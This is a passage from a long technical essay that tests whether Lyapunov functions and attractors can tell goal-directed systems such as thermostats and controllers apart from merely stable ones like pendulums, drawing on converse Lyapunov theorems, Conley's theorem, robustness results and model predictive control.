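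He uses "good for" to mean that a state promotes the interests of something that can be better or worse off, whatever third parties may think. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A continual supply of water also keeps a bathtub vortex going, but it isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests.

Bedau's main evidence is a thought experiment in which a marble and bowl acquire a use. In one version, a creature has a bowl-shaped organ containing a marble-like object, and the creature keeps its balance if the object stays at the bottom. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a flat surface to measure how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, although it moves exactly as before. Bedau concludes that the added value made the system goal-directed.

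However, the thought experiment changes two things at once, because the marble now benefits a creature and also belongs to a larger control system, in which its position guides the creature's posture. The larger system has an attractor that the marble and bowl alone lack, namely the creature's upright stance, and an attractor theorist could attribute the goal to that attractor. Bedau anticipates this kind of objection and replies that a complicated solar system could contain a marble-like part without having any goal. But the solar system doesn't use that part's position to correct anything, so the comparison shows only that size and complexity are not enough for a goal.

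A better comparison would keep the feedback and remove the benefit. Suppose a two-legged machine that balances using a marble in a bowl came together by accident on an empty planet. It rights itself after every push, but this benefits nothing. If the machine has the goal of staying upright, then having a goal doesn't require value, but if not, Bedau is right that feedback alone isn't enough. People will probably disagree about whether it has a goal, but it is much less clearly goalless than a pendulum.

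Bedau presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He adds in a note that a system need not actually benefit anyone, because it can be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. This accommodates useless inventions but makes the condition harder to apply. It is also slightly at odds with his argument that goals cannot depend on human interest. He reasons that there must be undiscovered organisms whose goals nobody cares about, and that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't make the marble goal-directed.

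The value account would handle malfunction well. The faulty thermostat is still directed at 20 degrees if that is the temperature its users need, and the bird's goal is to kill because it needs to eat. But the account poses a serious problem for a purely descriptive theory. If the same marble and bowl can be part of a goal-directed system in one setting and not in another, with identical motion in both, then no Lyapunov function for the marble can determine whether the system is goal-directed. An observer would have to know who or what benefits.

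This need not make goals subjective. Bedau argues that a plant's health is a fact biologists can investigate, and that his account is compatible with many theories of value. Barandiaran and Rama take a related approach in their preprint, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They describe goals as transient attractors, but base the standards that make error possible on an organism's self-maintenance.

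### A pendulum, a thermostat and a candle flame

Those who want to keep attractors central to the account have other options. Flint accepts the pendulum as a weak case on a continuum. Heylighen requires an energy flow that keeps the system far from equilibrium. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr required an internal program. The table shows the results of applying these criteria and the value account to three systems.

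| Criterion | Damped pendulum | Thermostat | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small target and broad basin, by degrees | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Attractor far from equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal program | No | Depends on what counts as a program | No |
| Good for something | No | Yes | Only if something benefits from it |

The continuum answers Nagel's worry that a concept covering nearly everything would be superfluous. Temperature also applies to every object, and it is useful because objects differ in it. The continuum still needs a scale that puts the three systems in a sensible order, and basin size doesn't provide one. A pendulum recovers from almost any push, while a sharp puff of air puts out a candle. If we count only pushes to the moving part, the pendulum is the most robust of the three.

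Flint also counts the different ways someone can perturb a system. A thermostat does better on this measure because it copes with open windows, changes in the weather and extra people in the room. A steady push is especially informative. A sideways force of a tenth of the bob's weight shifts a pendulum's resting position by about 6 degrees for as long as the force lasts, whereas a regulator with integral feedback, which accumulates its past errors, can return exactly to its set point even under a steady push. But someone still has to choose which kinds of perturbation to count.

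*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* orders the continuum differently, from ordinary systems that move downhill on an energy landscape to systems that can go around obstacles. The latter move away from their goal in the short term to get closer in the long term. This ability separates a woodpecker from a pendulum better than basin size does. It also complicates the Lyapunov test. Distance to the goal is the most obvious candidate function, but it rises during a detour, so it fails for the systems that look most goal-directed. Another function, such as the length of the remaining route, may still fall.

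Heylighen's energy condition excludes the pendulum because the bob comes to rest where no energy flows. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* uses a pendulum coming to rest to illustrate an equilibrium that acts as an attractor. But a pendulum can easily be made to meet the condition. In a pendulum clock, a falling weight gives the pendulum a small kick on each swing, so it settles into a swing of a particular size and returns to it after a nudge. The pendulum now has an attractor far from equilibrium, but it's hard to see how the kick could have given it a goal. The elaborate pendulum that Bedau designed to defeat S6 also meets the condition, since its electromagnet provides the restoring force only while the waterfall supplies power.

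The candle flame is a more natural problem, since it meets the energy condition and recovers after a slight draft. Some researchers welcome this kind of result. *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures* reports "a surprising end-directedness" in nonliving systems that need a constant supply of energy. Others want a stricter condition. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that self-organizing processes tend to undermine themselves, and that goals require two or more such processes, linked so that each limits the others. A flame fails this standard because it uses up the wax that sustains it and no second process limits it.

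Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest a relocation test for biologists. An entity passes if it could maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce after being moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Free-living cells and most organisms pass. Genes and most organs fail because they survive only in a particular position within a larger system. Passing only makes something a candidate for goal-directedness. The kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in blood would presumably fail too, which leaves the organism as the candidate. A thermostat can't maintain itself anywhere, but Bourrat and Barron deliberately restrict their test to biology.

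Mayr called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end state simply by following natural laws. His examples were a falling rock and a red-hot iron bar that cools to the temperature of the air. He called processes "teleonomic" if they reach their end because a program controls them. The pendulum and the flame are teleomatic, so his criterion matches the common judgment that neither is goal-directed.

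Whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed depends on what counts as a program. In *The Autonomy of Biology*, a lecture on what sets biology apart from physics, Mayr describes genetic programs as unique to life and finds nothing comparable in inanimate nature. But in an earlier passage, reproduced on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), he describes an individual's genetically based actions as no more and no less purposive than those of a suitably programmed computer, and calls this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness".

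On the more generous view, a digital thermostat with a stored temperature has a program. An old-fashioned one may have only a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and opens a switch. If the shape and position of that strip count as a program, it's hard to explain why the shape of a marble's bowl doesn't. If they don't count, only one of two thermostats that control a room in the same way has a goal.

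A program provides the standard that a Lyapunov function lacks. The digital thermostat with the faulty sensor still stores its setting of 20 degrees while it holds the room at 23. But an observer can't infer that setting from the room's temperature, however long the record. They would have to open the thermostat or look at its dial.

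## Converse theorems: when a decreasing function must exist

One small correction to the damped pendulum's energy gave a strict Lyapunov function, and such a function had to exist. Lyapunov's direct theorem uses a decreasing function to prove that an equilibrium is stable. Converse theorems prove the reverse, that a stable equilibrium always has such a function, whether or not anyone can write it down.

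### What the theorems guarantee

Take a system dx/dt = f(x) with f continuous, and suppose that x* is an asymptotically stable equilibrium with basin B. Then there is a function V, defined on the whole of B, such that

- V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else in B;
- dV/dt is negative everywhere in B except at x*;
- V grows without limit toward the edge of B, and toward infinity if B extends that far;
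- V is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order.

Lyapunov proved a converse for linear systems, where the velocity is a fixed matrix times the state and V can be found by algebra. The general case took another half century. According to Kellett, José Luis Massera gave the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability in 1949. In the summer of 1955, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil each submitted a paper proving that a smooth V exists. Kurzweil's theorem covers the whole basin and holds even for equations that allow several trajectories from the same starting state.

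Later authors extended the result to attractors that are sets. Kellett gives an example in the plane where every trajectory except the one at the origin spirals onto the circle of radius 1 and keeps going round. The distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = r(1 − r²). The function (r² − 1)²/4 falls at the rate r²(r² − 1)², so it decreases everywhere except at the origin and on the circle. It measures the approach to the circle but does not measure the motion around it. For attractors that are closed and bounded, ordinary asymptotic stability is enough for such theorems because, as *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) points out, it already implies the stronger, uniform kind, in which nearby trajectories all approach at some common minimum pace.

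Together, the direct and converse theorems show that a strict Lyapunov function exists if and only if the system is asymptotically stable. A frictionless pendulum has no such function, because it returns to the same state on every swing, so V cannot keep decreasing. Milnor's point hopping around a circle has no Lyapunov function either, even though it always converges to 0. If it started just past 0, V would be almost zero, but the point would still have to cross the far side of the circle, where V is larger.

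An equilibrium can be stable without attracting nearby states. Kellett notes that some equilibria of this kind have only Lyapunov functions that depend on time as well as on the state, even when the equation of motion doesn't change with time.

### Adding up the rest of the journey

Massera's construction is simple to describe. Choose a weight α(s) for each distance s from the equilibrium, zero at s = 0 and increasing with s. Follow the trajectory from a starting state x all the way to its end, and add up the weight along the way:

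V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(distance of x(t) from x*) dt

Here x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x. As the system moves, the part of the trajectory it has already covered drops out of the total, so V falls at exactly the rate α. Control engineers call this total the cost-to-go, though here it is calculated for a system that has no choices to make. Even a marble in a bowl of syrup has a cost-to-go, because anyone can assign a cost to the only path it can take.

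The sum runs over infinite time, so it may not be finite. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, illustrate the problem with dx/dt = −x³. From a start x₀ the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / √(1 + 2x₀²t)

This converges to 0, but slowly. Going from 1 to 0.1 takes 49.5 time units, and reaching 0.01 takes about 5,000. With the weight x², the total up to time T is ½ ln(1 + 2x₀²T), which grows without bound. The weight |x|^(5/2) gives a finite total, 2√|x|, but its graph is infinitely steep at the equilibrium. The weight x⁴ avoids both problems. It gives the total x²/2, which is smooth and falls at the rate x⁴.

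Massera's lemma guarantees that a suitable weight exists whenever the distances of a group of trajectories all stay below some curve g(t) that falls to zero, however slowly. The weight increases with distance but is so small near the equilibrium that the total is finite for every trajectory in the group. For any growing function h(t), we can also choose the weight so that the integral of its slope times h(t) is finite. If h(t) bounds how strongly a small change in the starting point affects the state at time t, we can differentiate V because this second integral is finite.

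Kellett gives an explicit weight that makes the total finite. In simplified form, consider all trajectories that start within distance 1 of the equilibrium, and let T(s) be the time by which the slowest has come within distance s. The weight at distance s is then s·e^(−T(s)). At time t, no trajectory is farther out than the slowest one, so its weight is at most e^(−t), and the total is at most 1. A trajectory that starts farther away in the basin comes within distance 1 in finite time, so this earlier stretch adds a finite amount to the total.

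For dx/dt = −x³, this recipe gives the state 0.1 a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²³. V satisfies the theorem, but it falls too slowly there for any instrument to detect, so an observer could not tell from measurements alone that it was decreasing.

The construction also requires the information an observer would want to learn from V. It measures distances to the equilibrium and adds up the weights along complete trajectories. Unlike the direct theorem, it requires solving the equation, which would already show where every trajectory ends.

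### Finding the edge of the basin

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, work out the construction for dx/dt = −x + x³, the system in which 0 attracts every state between −1 and 1. With the weight x², V must satisfy

V′(x)(−x + x³) = −x²

so V′(x) = x/(1 − x²). Since V is zero at 0,

V(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²)

This function grows without limit as x approaches −1 or 1, the two edges of the basin. This happens because a trajectory that starts closer to an edge stays near it longer, as the table shows, and accumulates a weight of nearly 1 per unit of time there.

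| Starting state | Time to reach 0.5 | V(x) | W(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 0.830 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 1.959 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 3.66 | 3.108 | 0.998 |

In general, too, V is finite on the basin and nowhere else, provided that the weight is suitable and does not fade to zero far from the equilibrium. A system that starts inside the basin gets close to the equilibrium in finite time, and the weight it accumulates after that is finite. A system that starts outside always stays at least some fixed distance away, so its total grows without limit.

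V increases with the time a trajectory takes to get near the equilibrium, and both must grow without limit as the starting state approaches the edge of the basin. Otherwise, trajectories from states ever closer to some edge state would all get near the equilibrium within a fixed time. By continuity, the trajectory from the edge state would too, so the edge state would belong to the basin. This is impossible because the basin is an open set and doesn't contain its edge.

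The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov turned this into an exact description of the basin. His method replaces V by a function that stays between 0 and 1, such as W = 1 − e^(−aV) for some positive constant a. By Zubov's theorem, an open region around the equilibrium is the whole basin if and only if it has continuous functions W and Ψ such that

- both are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and neither gets arbitrarily close to zero away from the equilibrium;
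- W stays below 1 inside the region and approaches 1 at its edge;
- along trajectories, dW/dt = −Ψ(1 − W).

In the example, a = 2 gives W = x², the squared distance from the equilibrium and the most obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²), which has Zubov's form with Ψ = 2x². The basin is exactly the set of states where W is less than 1.

The theorem also rules out regions that are too large. If the basin extended from −2 to 2, W would have to be falling at x = 1, because Ψ and 1 − W would both be positive there. But x = 1 is an equilibrium, so W stays constant there.

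A proposal that goals have broad basins needs a way to measure their breadth, and Zubov's theorem provides one in principle. But *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (2025) notes that exact formulas for the theorem's function W are known for only a limited number of systems.

### Conley's theorem

So far each function has belonged to a single attractor and its basin. The mathematician Charles Conley proved a theorem about the entire state space, which covers systems with many attractors and systems that never settle. The space must be compact, which for the spaces considered here means bounded and including its own edges, like a circle or a closed interval. Conley stated the theorem in a 1978 monograph, but the paper containing the proof was not published until 1988, according to an accompanying note, *Some comments on 'The gradient structure of a flow'*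 (1988).

The theorem divides the states into those that the system can return to, if small shifts are allowed, and those that it leaves for good. In a system that moves in steps, a state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, some path leads from the state back to itself when we may shift the state by less than ε after each step. In a system that moves continuously, the shifts must also be at least a time T apart, and such a path must exist for every ε and T. Otherwise, we could steer the state anywhere by shifting it constantly.

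*The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) gives two examples in which a point moves around a circle in discrete steps. Each step takes the angle θ to θ + α cos θ in the first example and to θ + α cos² θ in the second, where 0 < α < 1/2. Both have the same two fixed points, at the top of the circle (θ = π/2) and at the bottom (θ = −π/2).

With cos θ, the point climbs toward the top on both sides. Once it has left the bottom, tiny shifts can't bring it back, so only the two resting points are chain recurrent. The function −sin θ decreases at every step between them.

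With cos² θ, the point always moves counterclockwise. It approaches the top from the right and the bottom from the left. A tiny shift past the top lets it continue down the left side, and another past the bottom lets it climb the right side again, so every state on the circle is chain recurrent. No continuous function can fall along this loop without rising somewhere, so a function that never rises must be constant. In both examples, every undisturbed trajectory converges to a resting place, so an observer who recorded only the endpoints would miss the difference between the examples.

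Two states belong to the same chain-recurrent component if the system can get from each to the other with arbitrarily small shifts to its state along the way. Conley's theorem provides a continuous function that is constant on each component, takes different values on different components, and strictly decreases along every trajectory outside them.

Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, outline how to build it:

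1. Take an attractor A and its "repeller" A*, the set of states that never approach A. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x to A, divided by the sum of the distances to A and to A*. It is 0 on A and 1 on A*, but it can rise temporarily along a trajectory.
2. Replace ℓ(x) by k(x), the highest value that ℓ will have from now on. It can't rise, because the future only gets shorter, but it can stay flat for a while.
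3. Average k over the future, giving less weight to later times. The average falls strictly on the way from A* to A.
4. Do this for every attractor. There are at most countably many, so they can go in a list. Divide the nth function by 3ⁿ and add them all up.

When a system goes around an obstacle, its distance ℓ from the goal can increase. Replacing ℓ with its highest value from the present onward solves this problem, because that maximum doesn't increase along the trajectory. As with Massera's construction, computing it requires knowing the rest of the trajectory.

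For the double well dx/dt = x − x³, the earlier function V = (x² − 1)²/4 fails the condition about different values, because it ends at zero in both wells. Adding x³/6 − x⁵/10 to V fixes this for states between −2 and 2. The sum still decreases over time everywhere in that range except at the three equilibria, but it ends at −1/15 in the left well and at 1/15 in the right one. Subtracting the same expression also works and makes the right well the lower one, so the function can distinguish the two wells, but the dynamics don't determine which one ranks higher.

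Conley's function can also be constant where another Lyapunov function decreases. Bernardi and colleagues describe a circle on which every state in one arc is at rest and all other states move clockwise. A series of small shifts can carry the state across the arc, so the entire circle is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant. Another Lyapunov function decreases along the moving part of the circle and increases across the arc, where it can rise because no state moves.

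Robert Easton's stricter notion, strong chain recurrence, separates the two parts by requiring the sum of all the shifts to be arbitrarily small. Crossing the arc takes shifts that add up to at least its length, so the moving states are no longer recurrent. Roughly speaking, Conley's version allows a small error at every step for as long as the system runs, while Easton's limits the total error. In 2015 Albert Fathi and Pierre Pageault proved a counterpart of Conley's theorem for strong chain recurrence in reversible systems that move in steps.

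### A clock also has a decreasing function

If the only requirement is that some function of the state decreases, every system passes. Kellett describes a standard device for equations that change with time, which is to treat time as one more component of the state. The state becomes (x, t), with

dx/dt = f(x, t)

dt/dt = 1

The function −t doesn't depend on f, so it now decreases at a constant rate along every trajectory, whether the system is a thermostat, a frictionless pendulum or the weather.

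The function −t is not a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, since it has no lowest value and the enlarged system has no equilibrium. Conley's theorem doesn't apply either, because the time axis is unbounded. The clock is an objection only to careless versions of the proposal, which count any steady decrease as evidence of direction. But such versions are tempting in practice, because many real systems contain something that works like a clock. For example, the negative of a car's odometer reading only decreases, regardless of where the driver is going.

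Requiring a lowest value doesn't always exclude a clock, because some clocks run down. A cleaning robot with no charger, for example, loses charge from any starting state until its battery is flat, and then it stops for good. The flat-battery states form an attractor whose basin contains every state, and the charge is lowest on the attractor and decreases everywhere else. By the attractor test, the robot is directed at a flat battery, though anyone watching would say it is trying to clean the floor.

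### What a more selective test could require

If an observer already knows that a state is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, learning that it has a Lyapunov function adds no evidence that the state is a goal, because the function would exist whether or not it was one. If the observer doesn't know this, finding a Lyapunov function proves stability and may certify part of the basin, but any evidence it gives for a goal comes from the stability. A test that separates goal-directed systems from other stable ones needs a further condition, and several natural candidates exclude very little.

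The shape of the basin is no help. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove that a continuous change of coordinates, with a continuous inverse, turns the motion on the whole basin of any asymptotically stable equilibrium into

dy/dt = −y

The only substantial requirement is that trajectories exist for all past and future times. The proof starts from the function V that a converse theorem supplies. Every trajectory except the equilibrium crosses a given level surface of V exactly once. This surface has the topology of a sphere, a fact that in some dimensions relies on Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In the new coordinates, the crossing point gives a state's direction from the origin and e^τ gives its distance, where τ is the time left until the crossing, negative if the crossing is in the past. As time passes, τ falls at a constant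 rate, so the distance shrinks exponentially.

For dx/dt = −x + x³, the new coordinate is y = x/√(1 − x²), which satisfies dy/dt = −y exactly. Similarly, a damped pendulum on its basin has the same qualitative motion as any two-variable regulator that meets the theorem's conditions. The coordinate y also stretches the interval from −1 to 1 over the entire line, so a finite basin becomes infinite. A condition on the size of the basin therefore has to fix the units first, such as degrees or meters, and the pendulum meets the condition even then.

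Requiring a minimum rate of decrease has the same problem. Kellett notes that rescaling can always make a Lyapunov function fall exponentially, and that this implies nothing about how fast the system itself converges. For dx/dt = −x³, the function e^(−1/(2x²)), set to zero at x = 0, falls exactly like e^(−t), while the state takes 49.5 units of time to get from 1 to 0.1. Putting the condition on the state instead of the function doesn't fully solve the problem, because a condition on speed is meaningful only once the coordinates are chosen. In *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth proved that, outside dimensions 4 and 5, every globally asymptotically stable equilibrium becomes exponentially stable in suitable coordinates.

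In gradient descent, a system descends a function by the steepest route, which depends on the metric used to measure distance in the state space. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) shows that, away from the attractor, some metric always makes the system follow the steepest descent of a given smooth Lyapunov function. In one dimension, choosing a metric amounts to dividing the slope by a positive factor. For example, the system dx/dt = −x descends the function x⁴, whose slope is 4x³, if the factor is 4x². (The factor is zero at x = 0, so the metric fails at the attractor itself.) Describing a brain as performing gradient descent on some cost function is therefore not very informative unless the theory also specifies the metric.

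Requiring the Lyapunov function to be a Morse function does exclude some stable systems. Wherever a Morse function's slope is zero, it must curve up or down in every direction, as x² does at 0 and x⁴, which is too flat there, doesn't. *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse* (2026) proves that some asymptotically stable equilibria have no Lyapunov function of this kind, but that hyperbolic ones, at which small deviations die out exponentially, always have one. The damped pendulum hanging straight down is hyperbolic, so it passes again. The condition separates fast convergence from slow convergence, a distinction that has no clear connection with having a goal.

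The heated room and the bead in syrup can obey the same equation, so no condition on the basin, the rate of decrease or the form of the function can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires facts that are not in the equation, such as the energy supply.

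## Robustness to perturbation

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* requires an optimizing system to keep moving toward its target despite perturbations. A reviewer called this requirement redundant because a system still reaches its target after any perturbation that leaves it inside the basin of attraction.

The argument is correct for a single push. It also means that once an observer has established plasticity, persistence in the sense of recovering from single pushes is not separate evidence of a goal.

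Repeated pushes can move a system out of its basin even if each one would be harmless to the system at rest, because the next push may arrive before the system has recovered. Suppose the two-well system dx/dt = x − x³ is at rest at 1, and someone pushes it to the left by 0.5 every 3 units of time. It gets back to about 0.996 each time, so it stays in the same basin however many pushes follow. If the pushes come every 1 unit of time, the system gets back to only 0.84, then 0.70, then 0.49, and the fourth push takes it just past 0 into the other basin.

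A change to the dynamics also differs from a push. Flint's barrier across the slope of a valley creates a new resting place partway down without moving the ball. Because Flint's systems are closed, the barrier is part of the configuration and placing it does count as a push, but the state space must then include every possible barrier and whoever might place it. Nobody can map a basin in such a space. In practice, observers describe a system by a few variables and treat everything else as outside interference.

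According to another comment on the essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished random from adversarial perturbations and considered a system more agentic the more kinds it withstands. Stable systems withstand some kinds just by being stable, so only withstanding the others can give evidence of agency beyond what convergence already gives.

### A steady push

Suppose a constant force pushes the two-well system to the left with strength c:

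dx/dt = x − x³ − c

For x > 0, the restoring velocity x − x³ is largest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577), where it equals 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). A constant leftward push weaker than this maximum moves the attractor to the left and shrinks its basin, while a stronger push eliminates the attractor.

| Strength of push c | Right-hand attractor | Left edge of its basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.879 | 0.209 |
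| 0.38 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| 0.4 | none | none |

At c = 0.4 the system ends near −1.16 from every starting state, but it takes about 17 units of time to get from 1 to 0 because it moves very slowly near 0.577. If the push stops before then, the system returns to 1, so the duration of a disturbance matters as well as its strength.

The Lyapunov function V = (x² − 1)²/4 no longer falls along every trajectory. With c = 0.2, it rises as the system moves from 1 to 0.879. The function V + cx does fall along every trajectory, but its minimum for x > 0 is at 0.879. An observer who didn't know about the force would take 0.879 for the target.

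### Why small errors are usually harmless

Mathematicians use differential inclusions to study errors that can vary from moment to moment. A differential inclusion gives each state a set of possible velocities instead of a single one, and the system may follow any of them. If every resulting trajectory converges, the system is stable under all of these errors.

Francis Clarke, Yuri Ledyaev and Ronald Stern (1998) studied systems in which each state allows a set of possible velocities. They proved that, under mild conditions, every trajectory converges stably to an equilibrium exactly when some smooth Lyapunov function decreases for every velocity in the set. Teel and Praly (2000), in *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate*, proved a more general result that also covers attractors that are sets. They showed that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if and only if the stability is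 robust, meaning that it survives some enlargement of the set of velocities at every state outside the attractor.

One half of this equivalence holds because an error in the velocity changes dV/dt by at most the size of the error times the steepness of V, so V keeps falling if the error is small enough. In the two-well system, V falls at the rate (x − x³)² and its steepness is |x − x³|, so V keeps falling as long as the error is smaller than |x − x³|. Between 0 and 1 this margin peaks at 0.385, which is the strength of the push that eliminates the attractor.

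The other half constructs V from robustness. Teel and Praly first replace the system with a slightly larger one, still stable, whose set of velocities varies more regularly from state to state. For each starting state, they take a weighted distance from the attractor, multiply it by e^t, and find the largest value the product reaches along any trajectory from that state. Finally, they smooth the resulting function. Smoothing introduces small errors, and the margin between the original system and the larger one absorbs them.

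Teel and Praly left open whether stability is always robust in their general setting, but it is robust for most of the systems considered here. Kellett reports that a closed and bounded attractor is always robust if the velocity varies continuously with the state. Cai, Teel and Goebel, in *Converse Lyapunov theorems and robust asymptotic stability for hybrid systems*, obtained similar results for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a room whose heater switches on and off.

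The redundancy objection therefore applies to persistent errors as well as single pushes. A marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum both tolerate a persistent error if it is small enough, so requiring this tolerance does not exclude them. However, the margin that the theorems guarantee can shrink to zero at the attractor, as |x − x³| does at x = 1, so even a weak constant force can change where the system ends up. To learn more than whether a system is stable, an observer has to ask how large an error it tolerates and how far the error displaces it.

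### A controller that never finishes

Systems that move in discrete steps can lack even a small margin of robustness, including some that have an obvious goal. In model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants, a controller computes the next few actions that would best meet its objective, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the resulting state.

*Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) shows that the cost of the best plan is a Lyapunov function under standard assumptions. After taking the first action, the controller can still follow the rest of the old plan and add a suitable final action. The cost of this plan is lower than that of the old one by at least the cost of the step just taken. The new best plan's cost can't be higher than this, so the best plan's cost falls at every step.

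Even so, such a controller may have no robustness at all. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) collected examples in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*. In *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, Teel explains that arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the system a fixed distance from the equilibrium that the controller was supposed to stabilize. According to an earlier conference paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), this can happen when the problem restricts which states the system may pass through, or when it restricts where each plan may end and the controller looks only a few steps ahead.

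A two-variable system shows how a restriction on the end of the plan can cause the failure. The state is (a, b), at distance r = √(a² + b²) from the origin, and the controller chooses a number u between 0 and 1. The next state is

(a(1 − u), ru)

Choosing u = 0 sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged, while choosing u = 1 sets a to zero and b to r, the distance from the origin. The controller plans two steps ahead, requires each plan to end exactly at the origin, and minimizes an objective that increases with r and u. If a is not zero, the only plan that works is u = 1 to clear a, then u = 0 to clear b. If a is already zero, the best plan starts with u = 0. The system therefore reaches the origin within two steps from any starting point.

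Suppose a small error adds 0.001 to a after every step. From (1, 0), the first action takes the system to (0, 1), and the error shifts it to (0.001, 1). Since a is not zero, the controller starts the two-step plan again with u = 1. This happens every time, so the controller never reaches the second action. After 1,000 steps the distance from the origin has grown from 1 to 1.0005. With a smaller error, the distance still grows, but more slowly.

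Without errors, this system has a Lyapunov function V, equal to 2r where a ≠ 0 and r where a = 0. V halves at the first step and reaches zero at the second, but it jumps at the line a = 0. No continuous function can replace it, because the state (0.001, 1) moves to a state almost identical to itself, and the function would have to fall by at least some fixed amount between the two, however close together they were.

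*On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions* (Kellett and Teel, 2006) proves that a discrete-time system is robustly stable if and only if it has a smooth Lyapunov function, and that a continuous one is enough to guarantee robust stability. A test for goals that accepts discontinuous Lyapunov functions will therefore accept systems that never reach their targets in practice.

A system can be robust even if one of its Lyapunov functions is discontinuous. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) studies a system in which an action u adds u to the first variable and u³ to the second. From (1, 1/9), the optimal three-step plan is to use u = −1/3 each time. Just below that point, no similar plan reaches the origin, and the minimum of the objective function jumps from about 1.9 to more than 3.7. The controlled system is still robust because one move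 takes it into a region that the line of jumps doesn't enter, and the jumps shrink to zero near the origin.

A simple remedy for the fragile controller is to replace the requirement to end exactly at the origin with a penalty for missing it. Missing by 0.001 is then penalized less than starting again, so the controller applies u = 0 and stays within about 0.001 of the origin on that step. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* applies penalties of this kind to three nonrobust examples from the literature.

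Obstacles cause a related problem. At some point in front of an obstacle, the routes to the left and right are equally good, and small measurement errors there can make a controller switch sides at every step. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, in *Hybrid MPC*, observe that the tolerance for measurement noise in such tasks shrinks to zero as the controller measures the state more often. This is a problem for a robustness test because the ability to go around obstacles, one of the better signs of a goal, can make a system more fragile than a marble.

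### Bounding the effect of a disturbance

In 1989 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability, which replaces the question of whether a system tolerates disturbances with a bound on their effect. Rawlings gives the version for systems that move in steps. Let |x(k)| be the distance from the target after k steps and w the disturbance. The system is input-to-state stable if

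|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + σ(largest |w| so far)

Here β increases with the initial distance and falls to zero as k grows, while σ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. The effect of the starting point therefore fades, and the remaining distance from the target is no larger than an amount set by the strongest disturbance. If the disturbance also falls to zero, the system converges to the target.

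The system dx/dt = −x + d satisfies the continuous version of the bound, since its distance from 0 is at most |x(0)|e^(−t) plus the largest value of |d|. But convergence from every start when d = 0 doesn't guarantee such a bound when the disturbance continues. The system dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + d converges to 0 from every start when d = 0, but its restoring velocity never exceeds 1/2, so a constant d of 0.6 sends x to infinity. Likewise, a constant torque greater than the largest torque gravity can exert keeps a damped pendulum turning forever.

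Rawlings therefore also defines a limited version, in which the bound holds only for disturbances below a certain size and only within a region that such disturbances cannot push the system out of. For the two-well system and disturbances up to 0.2, the states from 0.21 upward form such a region. This region is a more useful measure of a basin than the basin's undisturbed extent, because it excludes states from which a modest force would push the system out of the basin.

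The corresponding Lyapunov function changes over one step by at most −α(|x|) + σ(|w|), where α increases with distance from the target and σ again measures the effect of the disturbance. Far from the target, the first term outweighs the second and the function falls. Close to the target, the function may rise and fall indefinitely, so a rise there does not rule out a goal.

Preparing for disturbances can also reduce accuracy. Mannini and Rawlings (2026) analyze controllers designed for the worst disturbance within given limits. Such a controller may bring the system only to a neighborhood of its target, even if no disturbance ever occurs.

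### Noise and the quasipotential

Even an adversary can't drive the two-well system from 1 into the other basin with a disturbance that never exceeds 0.2. Random noise, however weak, will eventually drive it there because enough shocks in the same direction will occur close together.

Suppose the noise adds a variance of e to the position per unit of time. For small e, the average time to escape from the right-hand well grows like

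exp(2 × 0.25/e)

where 0.25 is the height of the hump above the bottom of the well. The factor is about 148 at e = 0.1 and about 22,000 at e = 0.05. Multiplying by 4.4, a constant that depends on the curvature of V at the well and the hump, gives average times of roughly 660 and 98,000 units.

The width of the basin doesn't appear in the formula. If we double the velocity everywhere, to dx/dt = 2(x − x³), the system follows the same paths to the same attractors, so the basins don't change. But the hump is now twice as high, so at e = 0.1 the factor rises from 148 to 22,000. An estimate of basin size, such as the fraction of sampled starting states that reach the target, can't detect this difference.

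Most systems with several variables don't simply move down the slope of some V, so there is no hump to measure. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell defined a substitute, the quasipotential. Take a path from the attractor to a state x and give it the cost

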